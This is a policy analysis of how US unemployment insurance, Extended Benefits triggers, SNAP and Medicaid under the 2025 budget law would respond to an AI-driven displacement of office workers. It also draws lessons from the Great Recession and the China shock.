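The law uses two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate is the ordinary state rate, averaged over three months, and counts everyone who is out of work and looking. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a percentage of workers in UI-covered jobs, averaged over 13 weeks. It leaves out unemployed people who don't collect regular benefits, including those who have used them up, so it is usually much lower than the total rate.

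Every state must have the 5 percent insured trigger below. The others are optional. The comparison with earlier years is known as a look-back.

| Trigger | Threshold | Look-back | Weeks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, required | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate, optional | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, optional | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same months in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
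| Total rate, optional, high unemployment | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | Up to 20 |

A state that passes several thresholds pays only the longest extension. According to CBPP, EB can last at most half as long as a state's regular UI, or 80 percent as long during high unemployment. The $100,000 worker in Florida, who gets 12 weeks of regular benefits, could therefore collect only six more, worth $1,650. In Washington, the same worker could collect 13 more weeks, worth $12,506, or 20 if the state's total unemployment rate passed 8 percent.

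The total-rate trigger is less common than it was a few years ago. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) shows it in 24 jurisdictions in December 2020, and *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) adds New Mexico by the following March. But the Congressional Research Service lists 13 jurisdictions that adopted the trigger only for as long as the federal government paid the whole cost of EB, which it stopped doing in September 2021. Excluding those 13 gives a rough picture for 2026, though some states may have changed their laws since.

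| Triggers in state law | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Required 5% insured trigger only | Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Michigan, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah, Wyoming |
| Required trigger and 6% insured option | 30 jurisdictions, including California, Texas, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Ohio |
| Total-rate trigger as well as the required one | Alaska, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Vermont, Washington |

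Most Americans therefore live in states where only the insured rate can trigger Extended Benefits. Texas is a partial exception, because its law brings the total-rate trigger back whenever the federal government pays the full cost.

States hesitate mainly because of the cost. Under permanent law, the federal government pays half of EB and the state pays the other half from its employer taxes, when its trust fund is already losing money. The federal half is also subject to automatic budget cuts, which the U.S. Department of Labor set at 5.7 percent for fiscal 2026.

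EB has stricter rules for workers than regular UI. They need the equivalent of 20 weeks of full-time work in their base period, and they can lose EB by refusing "any work within such individual's capabilities." An accountant whose occupation is shrinking could lose the payments by turning down a retail job. People who file from a state other than the one where they worked get only two weeks of EB unless it is active in both states. This limit could affect remote workers and people who move to look for a job.

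### Two percent of the labor force

In a hypothetical state with a labor force of one million, UI covers 900,000 jobs. The unemployment rate is 4 percent, so 40,000 people are unemployed, and a quarter of them, or 10,000, draw regular benefits. The insured unemployment rate is therefore 1.1 percent, close to the national insured rate.

Suppose AI then eliminates the jobs of 20,000 people, or 2 percent of the labor force, and all of them keep looking for work but find none for several months. The total unemployment rate rises to 6.0 percent, and the insured rate depends on how many of the 20,000 collect benefits.

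| Displaced workers who draw UI | Insured rate | Total rate | Total rate needed to reach the 5% insured trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Half | 2.2% | 6.0% | 11% |
| A quarter | 1.7% | 6.0% | 18% |

No trigger turns on in any of these cases, because unemployment is too low to reach the thresholds. The look-backs are met, since the total rate is 150 percent of its earlier level and the insured rate has risen by at least half. A state with the total-rate trigger would start to pay EB if the shock were slightly larger, at 2.5 percent of the labor force. In a state without that trigger, 3.5 percent of the labor force would have to lose their jobs if all of them collected benefits, and 7 percent if half did.

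In CBPP's latest table, unemployment is 5.2 percent in Connecticut and 5.1 percent in California. An increase of 2 percentage points would take Connecticut to 7.2 percent and turn on its total-rate trigger, while California would reach 7.1 percent and probably pay no Extended Benefits.

The insured trigger is even harder to reach in states that pay regular benefits for fewer weeks. If the 20,000 people lost their jobs in the same week in a state with a 12-week limit, they would all have left the insured count before the 13-week average fully reflected the layoffs. If 5,000 of the 20,000 stopped looking for work, the total unemployment rate would be 5.5 percent instead of 6.0.

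Averaging also delays the trigger when it does turn on. If a state's monthly unemployment rate jumped from 4 to 8 percent in January and stayed there, the three-month average would be 5.3 percent in January and 6.7 percent in February. The state would publish the February figure some weeks later, and the law adds a short wait before payments begin. Workers with 26 weeks of regular UI would still be covered, but a Florida worker laid off in early January would run out of benefits around the end of March.

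### Why benefits can end while unemployment is high

Because the look-back compares current unemployment with its recent past, a state can lose EB when its job market stops getting worse, even if it hasn't recovered. Suppose a larger shock raises a state's total rate from 4 to 9 percent and it stays at 9. For the first two years, the state passes the test because the rate was 4 percent in at least one of the two comparison years. After that, the rate was 9 percent in both. The state would now need a rate of 9.9 percent to keep paying EB, so the payments stop.

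When a state triggers off Extended Benefits (EB), everyone receiving them loses them at once, including people who have just started, and the state can't begin a new EB period for at least 13 weeks. Unlike a temporary recession, which might be mostly over by then, a lasting fall in demand for clerical work might continue.

Another flaw in the insured rate is that since 1980 it has excluded people on EB itself, so it falls as the unemployed move from regular to extended benefits. Bell and colleagues report that Minnesota's official insured rate had fallen to 4.80 percent in December 2020, just under the threshold, and EB ended for about 25,000 people. With people on extended benefits included, the rate was 7.41 percent and rising. A renewed emergency program soon covered many of those affected, but only because Congress voted to renew it. A Senate bill would count EB recipients in the insured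 rate and drop its look-back, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025).

### Up to 99 weeks

The Great Recession began in December 2007. In June 2008 Congress created Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC), a temporary program that at first paid 13 weeks of benefits to people who had used up regular UI. By early 2009 it paid 20 to 33 weeks, depending on the state's unemployment rate, according to NELP (2009). Congress lengthened it again in November 2009, which allowed a worker in one of the hardest-hit states to collect benefits for nearly two years.

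| Benefit | Weeks | Total unemployment rate required |
|---|---|---|
| Regular UI | 26 | None |
| EUC, tier 1 | 20 | None |
| EUC, tier 2 | 14 | None |
| EUC, tier 3 | 13 | 6% |
| EUC, tier 4 | 6 | 8.5% |
| EB | 20 | 8%, with a look-back |
| Total | 99 | |

EB came last in this sequence because states could choose the order. They normally shared the cost of EB, so they used the federal program first, as NELP explains. In February 2009 Congress temporarily took over nearly the whole cost of EB, and state legislatures responded by adopting temporary total-rate triggers. By 2012, 28 states had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2012). This suggests that many states will accept a more sensitive trigger if the federal government pays for it.

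The look-back became a problem by the end of 2010, when unemployment had been high for about two years. Congress let states compare current unemployment with three earlier years instead of two, and the Congressional Research Service found that 33 states did so. States with neither the three-year look-back nor the optional total-rate trigger had mostly been unable to pay EB in 2011 and 2012. Eventually, states lost EB even with the longer comparison. California lost it in May 2012, when its total unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, and nearly 100,000 people lost their payments. Its insured rate was only 3.89 percent. Bell and colleagues calculate that including extended claimants would have raised that rate to 7.56 percent, enough to keep EB going until about September. By mid-August no state qualified through the optional total-rate trigger or the three-year look-back, although national unemployment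 was still about 8 percent.

The temporary EUC program had no look-back, so it kept paying people in states where the automatic EB program had ended. But Congress shortened EUC in 2012 and let it expire at the end of 2013, more than a year after EB had largely stopped. Unemployment was then 6.7 percent, and nearly four million people had been out of work for more than six months. About 1.3 million people lost benefits at once when EUC expired.

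The Council of Economic Advisers and the Labor Department estimated in December 2013 that nearly 24 million workers had received EUC or EB since 2008. Recipients had to have qualified for regular UI first, so the extensions did not help most freelancers or new graduates. Weekly benefits stayed at the state's regular level, apart from a $25 supplement in 2009 and 2010. The full 99 weeks became available almost two years after the recession began, which was late but still in time for many who lost jobs in the worst months. Federal money kept the cost from falling on state trust funds.

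States could still weaken the extensions by shortening regular UI, because the number of federal weeks depended partly on how many weeks the state provided. Cutting the weekly benefit amount carried a larger penalty. North Carolina made such a cut in July 2013 and lost EUC altogether, six months before the program ended in the rest of the country.

### When the checks stop

Household spending falls much more when benefits run out than when the job ends. In *Consumer spending during unemployment*, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel followed UI recipients through bank records, which show income and purchases month by month. They point out that surveys usually record a household's spending only once during unemployment. A survey can therefore miss the month when payments stop.

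Ganong and Noel (2017), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, found that spending on nondurable goods and services fell by 6 percent at the start of unemployment, stayed fairly steady while UI lasted, and then dropped by another 13 percent when benefits ended. People cut back on necessities, with monthly grocery spending falling from $289 to $253, drugstore spending falling by 18 percent and medical copayments falling by 14 percent, according to slides by Ganong. Mortgage payments fell by only 4 percent, perhaps because missing a payment has worse consequences than buying cheaper food.

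The timing of the drop is surprising, since recipients can find out when their last payment is due. A household that planned ahead would save a little from each check and cut its spending gradually. Ganong and Noel (2019) conclude in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* that a lack of cash can't explain the pattern by itself, and that many people either give too much weight to the present or don't think far enough ahead. In the 2017 draft, they estimate that extending benefits smooths household spending at least three times as effectively as raising the weekly amount. This estimate doesn't count any jobs lost because people search longer, but it suggests that Florida's 12-week limit may do more harm than its low payments would alone.

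Other programs replace little of the income people lose when UI runs out. Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta used a Census Bureau survey to study people whose unemployment outlasted their benefits after the 2001 and 2007 to 2009 recessions. Losing UI cut their household income by about a third, and food stamps and other aid replaced only a small part of the loss. The share of these families in poverty nearly doubled.

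Longer benefits also helped people keep their homes. Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer compared mortgage defaults among states with different UI rules and estimated in 2018 that benefit expansions during the Great Recession prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. Preventing foreclosures supported house prices, which helped neighbors who had kept their jobs.

### Did the extensions raise unemployment?

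Extra weeks of benefits can raise unemployment by letting people search longer, as research on regular UI has found. They could also reduce hiring. If benefits give workers a better alternative to taking a job, employers may have to offer higher wages, and some openings may no longer be worth creating. But benefits also let the unemployed spend more, which lowers unemployment by supporting other people's jobs.

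Marcus Hagedorn, Fatih Karahan, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman argued in 2013 that the benefit extensions greatly reduced hiring. They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, assuming that these counties shared an economy even when their benefit limits differed. Employers consider future conditions when they hire, so they adjusted for how long people would have expected the extensions to last. They estimated that permanently raising the limit from 26 to 99 weeks would increase long-run unemployment from 5 to 10.5 percent. They attributed most of the lasting rise in unemployment after the recession to the extensions.

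The effect of longer benefits is hard to measure because states with worse slumps get more weeks, and a slump may cross the state border and affect the two sides unequally. The county unemployment figures also relied partly on statewide data, which can create differences at a border that don't exist in the local economy. In a 2021 study of border counties, Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube, Lucas Goodman and Ethan Kaplan used employers' payroll records instead and found no statistically significant effect on employment. Their most precise estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.32 percentage points in the share of people with jobs.

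Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis took a different approach to the problem in 2019. Benefit triggers use the unemployment rates available at the time, but statisticians later revise those rates. Two states might both have had unemployment of 8.4 percent according to the revised figures. If the first published figures were 8.6 percent in one and 8.3 percent in the other, only the first state would have passed the 8.5 percent threshold for EUC's fourth tier. Its extra six weeks of benefits would have come from a measurement error rather than a weaker economy. By comparing states with such errors, they estimated that the extensions raised national unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

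Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman objected that extensions caused by errors tend to be brief. An employer might ignore a few extra weeks of benefits that could soon disappear, but hire less if it expected 99 weeks of benefits to last for years. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used a model of hiring to turn their short-run results into an estimate for the whole recession, so that estimate depends partly on whether the model captures employers' expectations.

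The end of EUC provided another test because Congress cut off all states on the same date, but some lost many more weeks of benefits than others. Again comparing border counties, Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman estimated that the cutoff created 1.8 million jobs in 2014. Boone and colleagues studied the same episode and didn't find such an effect. Their data are better suited to measuring differences between counties, and their results agree with those of Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, who used an unrelated method. The small estimates are therefore more convincing, though a modest effect on job search remains likely.

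The best evidence for such an effect comes from Missouri. In April 2011 the state abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits for new claimants by 16 weeks, including the federal weeks they lost as a result. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. They found that each lost week of eligibility shortened time without a job by about a quarter of a week, which implies roughly four weeks for the whole cut. The people who found work sooner didn't appear to take jobs from others looking for work.

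Rothstein estimated in 2011 that the benefit extensions had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, at least half of it because recipients kept looking for work instead of leaving the labor force. But Rohan Kekre's 2023 model, which includes the effect of benefits on consumer spending, implies that unemployment would have been up to 0.4 points higher without the extensions.

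These estimates come from a period when jobs were scarce in nearly every industry, so unemployed people who searched harder often got jobs that someone else would have taken. If AI displaced clerks while other employers were hiring, longer benefits might delay the clerks' return to work by more than they delayed people's return in 2010. If AI reduced hiring across most office occupations at once, the Great Recession would be a closer guide.

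## SNAP and Medicaid after the 2025 budget law

Once UI runs out, SNAP is often the only regular income support a household can still get. It doesn't depend on past wages, so a graduate who has never held a job and an illustrator whose clients have switched to AI can both qualify. But it counts the income of everyone in the household, so a laid-off worker whose spouse has a decent job usually gets nothing.

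### Income limits and the benefit formula

A SNAP household is a group of people who live together and normally buy and cook food together. Spouses always count as one household, and so do parents and children aged 21 or younger. A 23-year-old graduate who lives with their parents can apply alone if they buy and cook their own food.

Most households must pass two income tests to qualify for SNAP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). Gross income can't exceed 130 percent of the federal poverty level, and net income, after deductions, can't exceed 100 percent. For a family of three, those limits are $2,960 and $2,277 a month through September 2027. States can raise the gross limit to as much as 200 percent of the poverty level, and more than half do. Under the ordinary federal rules, a family with more than $3,000 in savings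 is ineligible, though their home and retirement accounts don't count. All but about a dozen states have dropped the savings test.

The benefit formula is:

monthly benefit = maximum benefit − 0.3 × net income

The maximum monthly SNAP benefit is $306 for one person, $808 for three and $1,023 for four, according to the Department of Agriculture's annual update, *SNAP* (2026). To calculate net income, a family of three subtracts a standard $217 and 20 percent of any wages. It can also deduct housing costs above half of what remains, up to $769. UI counts as income but not as wages, so the 20 percent deduction doesn't apply to it.

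A state has 30 days to approve or reject a SNAP application, but it must pay households with almost no income or cash within seven days. The very poorest applicants can therefore get SNAP sooner than UI. Households also spend their benefits quickly, using 80 percent within two weeks and 97 percent within a month, according to data cited by Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2019).

### A laid-off clerk's family

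Suppose a clerk earning $40,000 a year has a spouse, a ten-year-old child and housing costs of $1,400 a month. The clerk loses the job and draws Florida's maximum UI payment of $275 a week, or $1,192 a month, for 12 weeks. The table uses the ordinary federal income limits.

| | Monthly UI | SNAP if the spouse has no job | SNAP if the spouse earns $2,200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoff | $0 | $0 | $0 |
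| During UI | $1,192 | $746 | $0 |
| After UI | $0 | $808 | $533 |

If the spouse has no job, the standard deduction reduces the family's countable income during UI to $975, and the full housing deduction reduces it further to $206. The SNAP formula subtracts 30 percent of that, or $62, from the maximum benefit of $808. When UI ends, the family loses $1,192 a month and gains only $62 in SNAP, because its benefit was already close to the maximum. Its monthly support falls by 58 percent, and the remaining $808 is all SNAP, which can be spent only on food.

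If the spouse earns $2,200 a month, the family's gross income during UI is $3,392, which is over the limit, so SNAP starts only after UI ends. It then replaces about 45 percent of the lost UI. A spouse's wage above $1,768 a month rules out SNAP while UI lasts, and one above $2,960 a month, or about $35,500 a year, rules it out afterward too. In a state with the 200 percent limit, this family could get a small benefit after UI if the spouse earned less than about $44,000 a year. In a state that applies the federal savings test, the family would get nothing if it had more than $3,000 in the bank.

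SNAP would reach few displaced professionals at first because unemployment benefits would put most of them over the income limit. A single worker in Washington who had earned $100,000 a year would receive about $4,169 a month in benefits, well over even the $2,660 limit set at 200 percent of the poverty line.

### SNAP in the last two recessions

SNAP grew enormously in the Great Recession, as the Congressional Research Service's figures show.

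| Fiscal year | People enrolled, monthly average | Monthly benefit per person | Total benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26.3 million | $96 | $30.4 billion |
| 2011 | 44.7 million | $134 | $71.8 billion |
| 2013 | 47.6 million | $133 | $76.1 billion |
| 2019 | 35.7 million | $130 | $55.6 billion |
| 2021 | 41.6 million | $214 | $107.0 billion |
| 2025 | 42.4 million | $188 | $95.8 billion |

Only part of this growth was automatic. Congress temporarily raised benefits in 2009 and suspended the program's strictest work requirement until September 2010. From 2019 to 2021, enrollment rose by 17 percent while the average benefit rose by 65 percent. Most of the extra spending in the pandemic therefore came from larger benefits, which Congress had to approve, rather than new enrollment.

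Ganong and Liebman (2013), in *The Decline, Rebound, and Further Rise in SNAP Enrollment*, attribute at least two-thirds of the rise in SNAP enrollment from 2007 to 2011 to local unemployment, and another 18 percent to looser income and savings limits together with the suspended work requirement. Take-up, the share of eligible people who enroll, reached 87 percent in 2011, far above the usual rate for UI. In the published version, Ganong and Liebman (2018) estimate that each additional percentage point of unemployment raises enrollment by 15 percent.

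By that estimate, an AI shock that raised unemployment by two points would increase enrollment by about 30 percent. The increase would probably be smaller if the shock mostly hit office workers, since more of them have savings or an employed spouse. *Cyclicality of the U.S. Safety Net* (Bitler, Hoynes and Iselin, 2020) finds that UI responds more strongly to unemployment than SNAP does, at least when the federal government pays for extra weeks of benefits.

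Conservative critics argue that SNAP expands more reliably than it contracts. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Large Would SNAP Be* (2025) points out that enrollment stayed high after unemployment began to fall. The institute's *How Policy and Demographics Are Reshaping SNAP* (2026) adds that enrollment since 2000 has grown faster than unemployment alone would predict, and that a 2021 increase in the maximum benefit has kept costs high. Enrollment was indeed higher in 2025 than in 2010, when unemployment was more than twice as high. But some of the lag after 2009 reflects how slowly low-wage workers recovered, and enrollment did fall by a quarter between 2013 and 2019.

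SNAP benefits also support local businesses. Ver Ploeg (2026), in *Recent SNAP Policy Changes Could Have Significant Effects on Food Security*, cites an estimate that each dollar of SNAP generates $1.54 of economic activity in a recession. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2025), in *SNAP cuts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, report $1.74 to $1.79 for the Great Recession and $1.61 for the pandemic increase. They also cite a finding that every $10,000 in new benefits created one job in rural counties and 0.4 in urban ones. The rural figure looks too high, because $10,000 in benefits would generate less than $18,000 of activity even at the highest of these estimates, and few full-time jobs cost so little. Still, SNAP spending would help a grocery store in a town that has lost its main office employer.

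### What the 2025 law changed

President Trump signed the budget law, also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4, 2025. The main changes that matter in a downturn are these:

| | Old rule | New rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults subject to the three-month limit | Ages 18 to 54 with no child under 18 at home | Ages 18 to 64 with no child under 14 at home | July 4, 2025 |
| Areas where states can waive the limit | Unemployment above 10%, or too few jobs | Unemployment above 10%, with a lower threshold in Alaska and Hawaii | July 4, 2025 |
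| State share of administrative costs | 50% | 75% | October 1, 2026 |
| State share of benefit costs | None | 0 to 15%, depending on payment errors | October 1, 2027, or later in some states |

The law also ended exemptions from the three-month limit for veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care. Refugees and people granted asylum can no longer get SNAP. Future updates to the maximum benefit can't raise it faster than inflation.

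The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the law to cut federal nutrition spending by almost $187 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Related Nutrition Programs in P.L. 119-21* (2025). The work rules account for about $69 billion of the savings and the new state share of benefits for $41 billion. CBO also estimated that the work rules would reduce enrollment by 2.4 million people in an average month, but it didn't estimate how many people would lose benefits in a recession.

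### The three-month limit

Adults subject to the limit can get SNAP for only three months in any three years, unless they spend at least 20 hours a week working or in an approved program. Looking for a job doesn't normally count toward those hours. Bauer and Schanzenbach therefore argue that the rule penalizes people who have just lost their jobs.

Anyone meeting UI's job-search requirements is exempt from the SNAP time limit, so their three months don't start until UI ends. A Florida worker would reach the limit about six months after the layoff, and a worker with 26 weeks of UI after about nine. The limit thus threatens workers less in the first weeks of an AI shock than in a long period of scarce jobs. Freelancers and graduates without UI don't get this delay.

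If the clerk's child were 15, both parents would be subject to the three-month limit. The three months would start immediately for a spouse with no job, and when UI ended for the clerk. About six months after the layoff, only the child would still be eligible, and the family's maximum benefit would drop from $808 to $306.

Training could keep the parents eligible, but there are few places. State SNAP training programs served about 315,000 people in fiscal 2024, when 7.9 million participants were in the groups now subject to the limit. States don't have to offer everyone a place. A parent who enrolled in college at least half-time could lose SNAP under a separate rule that makes most students aged 18 to 49 ineligible unless they work 20 hours a week or meet another exception.

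Ver Ploeg's review finds that most studies of work requirements show lower enrollment and no increase in employment. A requirement that doesn't raise employment in normal times is unlikely to do so when employers are cutting jobs. Supporters say work requirements encourage people to find jobs, according to The Hamilton Project (2026). USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) argues that people in areas with high unemployment could still meet the requirement through other activities, and urges states not to request waivers. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins accused many states of having "abused the system" by seeking waivers (Ballotpedia, 2025).

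The narrower waivers matter most in a downturn. Brookings' *Assessing SNAP work requirement waiver policies* applied the 10 percent threshold to the Great Recession, using three-month averages. A year after the recession began, only 248 counties, home to about 13 million people, would have reached it. Another 1,154 counties, with 126 million people, would have followed in the second year. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the change, calculates that only 10.7 percent of counties would have met a 10 percent threshold in the pandemic recession.

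Under the old rules, a state could also get a waiver if it qualified for Extended Benefits, or if an area lacked jobs in declining occupations or industries. The second option would have suited an AI shock, because a college town could lose thousands of clerical jobs without coming near 10 percent unemployment. States can still exempt a limited number of people at their discretion.

USDA tried to cancel the old waivers of 18 states in November 2025, but a federal court blocked the move after eight cities and several other groups sued. The department agreed in February 2026 to let the waivers run until their original expiry dates, according to Ballotpedia's *USDA guidance in response to litigation reinstates SNAP benefits for some ABAWDs* (2026). Nevada had already prepared to enforce the limit, and about 43,000 people there lost benefits on March 1. The state restored their benefits two days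 later.

### Shifting costs to the states

Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, including any increase when a state's unemployment rises. From October 2027, each state's share of that cost will depend on its payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments. A state will pay nothing if its error rate is below 6 percent, 5 percent of the cost if the rate is at least 6 but below 8 percent, 10 percent if it is at least 8 but below 10 percent, and 15 percent if it is 10 percent or higher.

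A state whose residents get $2 billion a year in SNAP and whose error rate is 9 percent would owe 10 percent of those benefits, or $200 million. If a recession raised benefits by 30 percent, the state would owe $260 million just as its tax revenue was falling. A surge in applications could also cause more mistakes. From fiscal 2029, each year's share depends on the error rate three years earlier, so the state would pay for mistakes made in a recession during the recovery.

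Ver Ploeg cites an Urban Institute estimate that states would owe an extra $980 million in the first year of a downturn as deep as the Great Recession if they all paid 10 percent of SNAP benefits. The institute estimates that 1.8 million households with a job loss would receive SNAP in that scenario. The extra cost is small compared with total state spending, but states would owe it on top of their regular bill, which CBPP puts at $9 billion, according to News From The States. State revenue is already flattening and pandemic-era surpluses are gone, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

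There is a reasonable case for making states pay for SNAP payment errors, because the national error rate was about 11 percent in 2024 and the federal government previously paid for all the benefits states gave out. But the rate doesn't measure fraud, and it doesn't count eligible applicants who are wrongly rejected. A state can therefore lower its error rate by demanding more paperwork, even if that keeps eligible people out. The law also cuts federal funding for the staff who check applications.

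The schedule can also reward higher error rates. States with rates of at least 13.33 percent get a one- or two-year delay, so a state at 13.4 percent could pay nothing in fiscal 2028 while one at 13.2 percent paid 15 percent of its SNAP benefit costs. Only nine states had rates below 6 percent in the latest federal data. A Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay states' share of benefit costs until October 2028, but the House version would not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026).

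CBO expects some states to leave SNAP, and Bauer and Schanzenbach agree. By leaving, the state in the example would save $200 million a year, but its residents would lose $1.8 billion in federal food benefits. Every state takes part in Medicaid, even though it has always required a state contribution. States are more likely to slow approvals and tighten eligibility than to withdraw from SNAP, but those changes would still weaken the program's response to a recession.

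### Falling enrollment

SNAP enrollment has already fallen much faster than CBO predicted. CBPP's *SNAP Tracker* estimates that it dropped by 5.7 million people, or nearly 14 percent, between July 2025 and August 2026. Arizona lost 49 percent of its participants, though enrollment there has since risen slightly. CBPP strongly opposes the law, but its national figures are consistent with federal data in Fortune (2026), which show a fall from 42.2 million people in May 2025 to 36.6 million a year later.

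Rollins presented the decline as a success in April, saying that "a lot of that is fraud," according to Xu (2026). Fraud doesn't explain the pattern very well. Children, who are exempt from the three-month limit, account for 42 percent of the drop in the 29 states with suitable data. Some may have lost benefits because their parents found better jobs or because of the new immigration rules. CBPP suspects that states trying to reduce errors are delaying or improperly denying applications.

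SNAP enrollment began falling before the law passed, so the law can't explain the whole decline. A stronger economy doesn't explain much of it. By Ganong and Liebman's estimate, unemployment would have to fall by roughly one percentage point to reduce enrollment this much, but unemployment had risen by early 2026. SNAP was therefore shrinking when an automatic stabilizer should have been growing.

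### Health insurance after a layoff

A worker who loses a job with health insurance usually loses the insurance too, often at the end of the month. A federal law, COBRA, lets most people who worked for an employer with at least 20 staff keep the plan for up to 18 months, but they must pay the whole premium plus a 2 percent fee. Family coverage through an employer averaged about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health policy group KFF. At that price, family coverage under COBRA costs about $2,300 a month, nearly twice the most that Florida's UI pays in a month.

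Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, is much cheaper for those who can get it. In states that expanded it under the Affordable Care Act, adults under 65 qualify with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level, or about $3,140 a month for a family of three. Eligibility depends on current monthly income, not savings, so the clerk's family could qualify within weeks if the spouse had no job. If the spouse earned $2,200 a month, the parents would have to wait until UI ended.

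Ten states, including Florida, have not expanded Medicaid. In those states, adults without children generally can't qualify however poor they are, and parents qualify only if their incomes are very low.

The other main option is a plan from the Affordable Care Act's marketplace, which workers have 60 days to enroll in after losing job-based insurance. Subsidies depend on income for the whole calendar year. Congress let the larger subsidies it introduced in 2021 expire at the end of 2025, which restored an income cutoff at 400 percent of the poverty level. The cutoff is about $63,800 for a single person buying coverage for 2027. A worker earning $100,000 a year who was laid off at the end of August would already have earned too much to get a subsidy for the rest of that year, even with no other income.

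Someone laid off in Florida in December could instead have too little income to qualify for help. If they collected $3,300 in UI the next year and found no work, their income would be below the poverty level, the minimum for a marketplace subsidy, and they would probably get neither the subsidy nor Medicaid. The 2025 law also now requires people who underestimate their income to repay the entire excess subsidy, so a displaced worker who finds a good job in the fall could owe thousands of dollars at tax time.

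The law also introduces a national work requirement for adults who get Medicaid through the expansion. States must start enforcing it by January 1, 2027, though the federal government can extend the deadline to as late as the end of 2028. Adults aged 19 to 64 must spend 80 hours a month on work, training or community service, attend school at least half-time, or earn at least what 80 hours of minimum-wage work pays. Parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health problems are exempt.

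A newly laid-off worker can probably meet Medicaid's work requirement when first applying, because the test covers the one to three months before the application. Renewal, which the law requires every six months for this group, is harder because a Florida-style UI benefit would have run out by then and applying for jobs doesn't count as work. People who lose Medicaid for failing the requirement can't get marketplace subsidies instead.

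States can exempt people from Medicaid's work requirement in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or 1.5 times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4 percent, a county would qualify at 6 percent, compared with more than 10 percent for a SNAP waiver. This would help in a local shock, but if AI raised unemployment to 6 percent across the country, the threshold would rise to 8 percent and most counties might not reach it. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that Congress gave no reason for treating the two programs differently.

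Supporters of the Medicaid work requirement argue, as they do for SNAP, that adults who can work should do so in return for public help. The best test so far was in Arkansas, which introduced a similar requirement in 2018. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment, and many who lost coverage seem to have been working or exempt but failed to report it. CBO estimated that the national requirement would leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034.

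States pay part of Medicaid's cost and often cut the program when their revenue falls, a long-standing weakness that the 2025 law now brings to SNAP. Congress therefore temporarily raised the federal share of Medicaid costs in recent recessions. The federal government permanently pays 90 percent of the cost for adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, which limits what states would pay if many people lost their jobs and enrolled. But some state offices handle both programs, and in a rapid AI shock they would have to check work hours for both while new applications piled up.

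## What public benefits replaced in the China shock

In the China shock of the early 2000s, competition from Chinese factories eliminated jobs in many American manufacturing towns, and most of those jobs never came back. The episode is useful for judging the American safety net because researchers have followed the affected places for nearly 20 years, long after UI and any extension of it would have run out.

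Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, with the fastest growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

### Isolating the effect of Chinese imports

Factory jobs could have disappeared for other reasons, such as automation. To separate the causes, the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market. Zones that made furniture, toys or clothing faced much more Chinese competition than zones with other industries. The measure of exposure is:

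exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of national jobs in the industry × rise in imports from China) ÷ number of workers in the zone

Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers has 2 percent of the country's furniture jobs. The formula assigns the zone $200 million of those imports, or $2,000 per worker. In the average zone, exposure rose by about $1,880 per worker per decade.

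Simply comparing zones could still mislead. A housing boom, for example, would increase both furniture imports and American furniture jobs, which would hide the harm from imports. Autor and his coauthors therefore used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict how much Chinese imports would rise in each American industry. If Chinese furniture sales rose in all these countries at once, the most likely cause was a change in China. The method would fail if demand for the same goods had shifted in every rich country at the same time.

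China's history makes that less of a worry. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) point out in *The China Shock* that the country's export boom surprised most observers and came largely from China catching up after decades of isolation and central planning.

### Jobs, incomes and migration to 2019

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the damage lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, estimate that by 2019 this competition had reduced the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total decline since the start of the century. Other industries replaced few of the lost jobs, so 86 percent of the loss translated into a lower overall employment rate.

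Personal income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less from 2000 to 2019 in a zone with high exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (the 25th). Few people moved away. The number of residents aged 25 to 39 fell by about 4 percent in the high-exposure zone relative to the low-exposure one, and some foreign-born workers left, but the researchers found no clear change among residents aged 40 to 64 as a whole.

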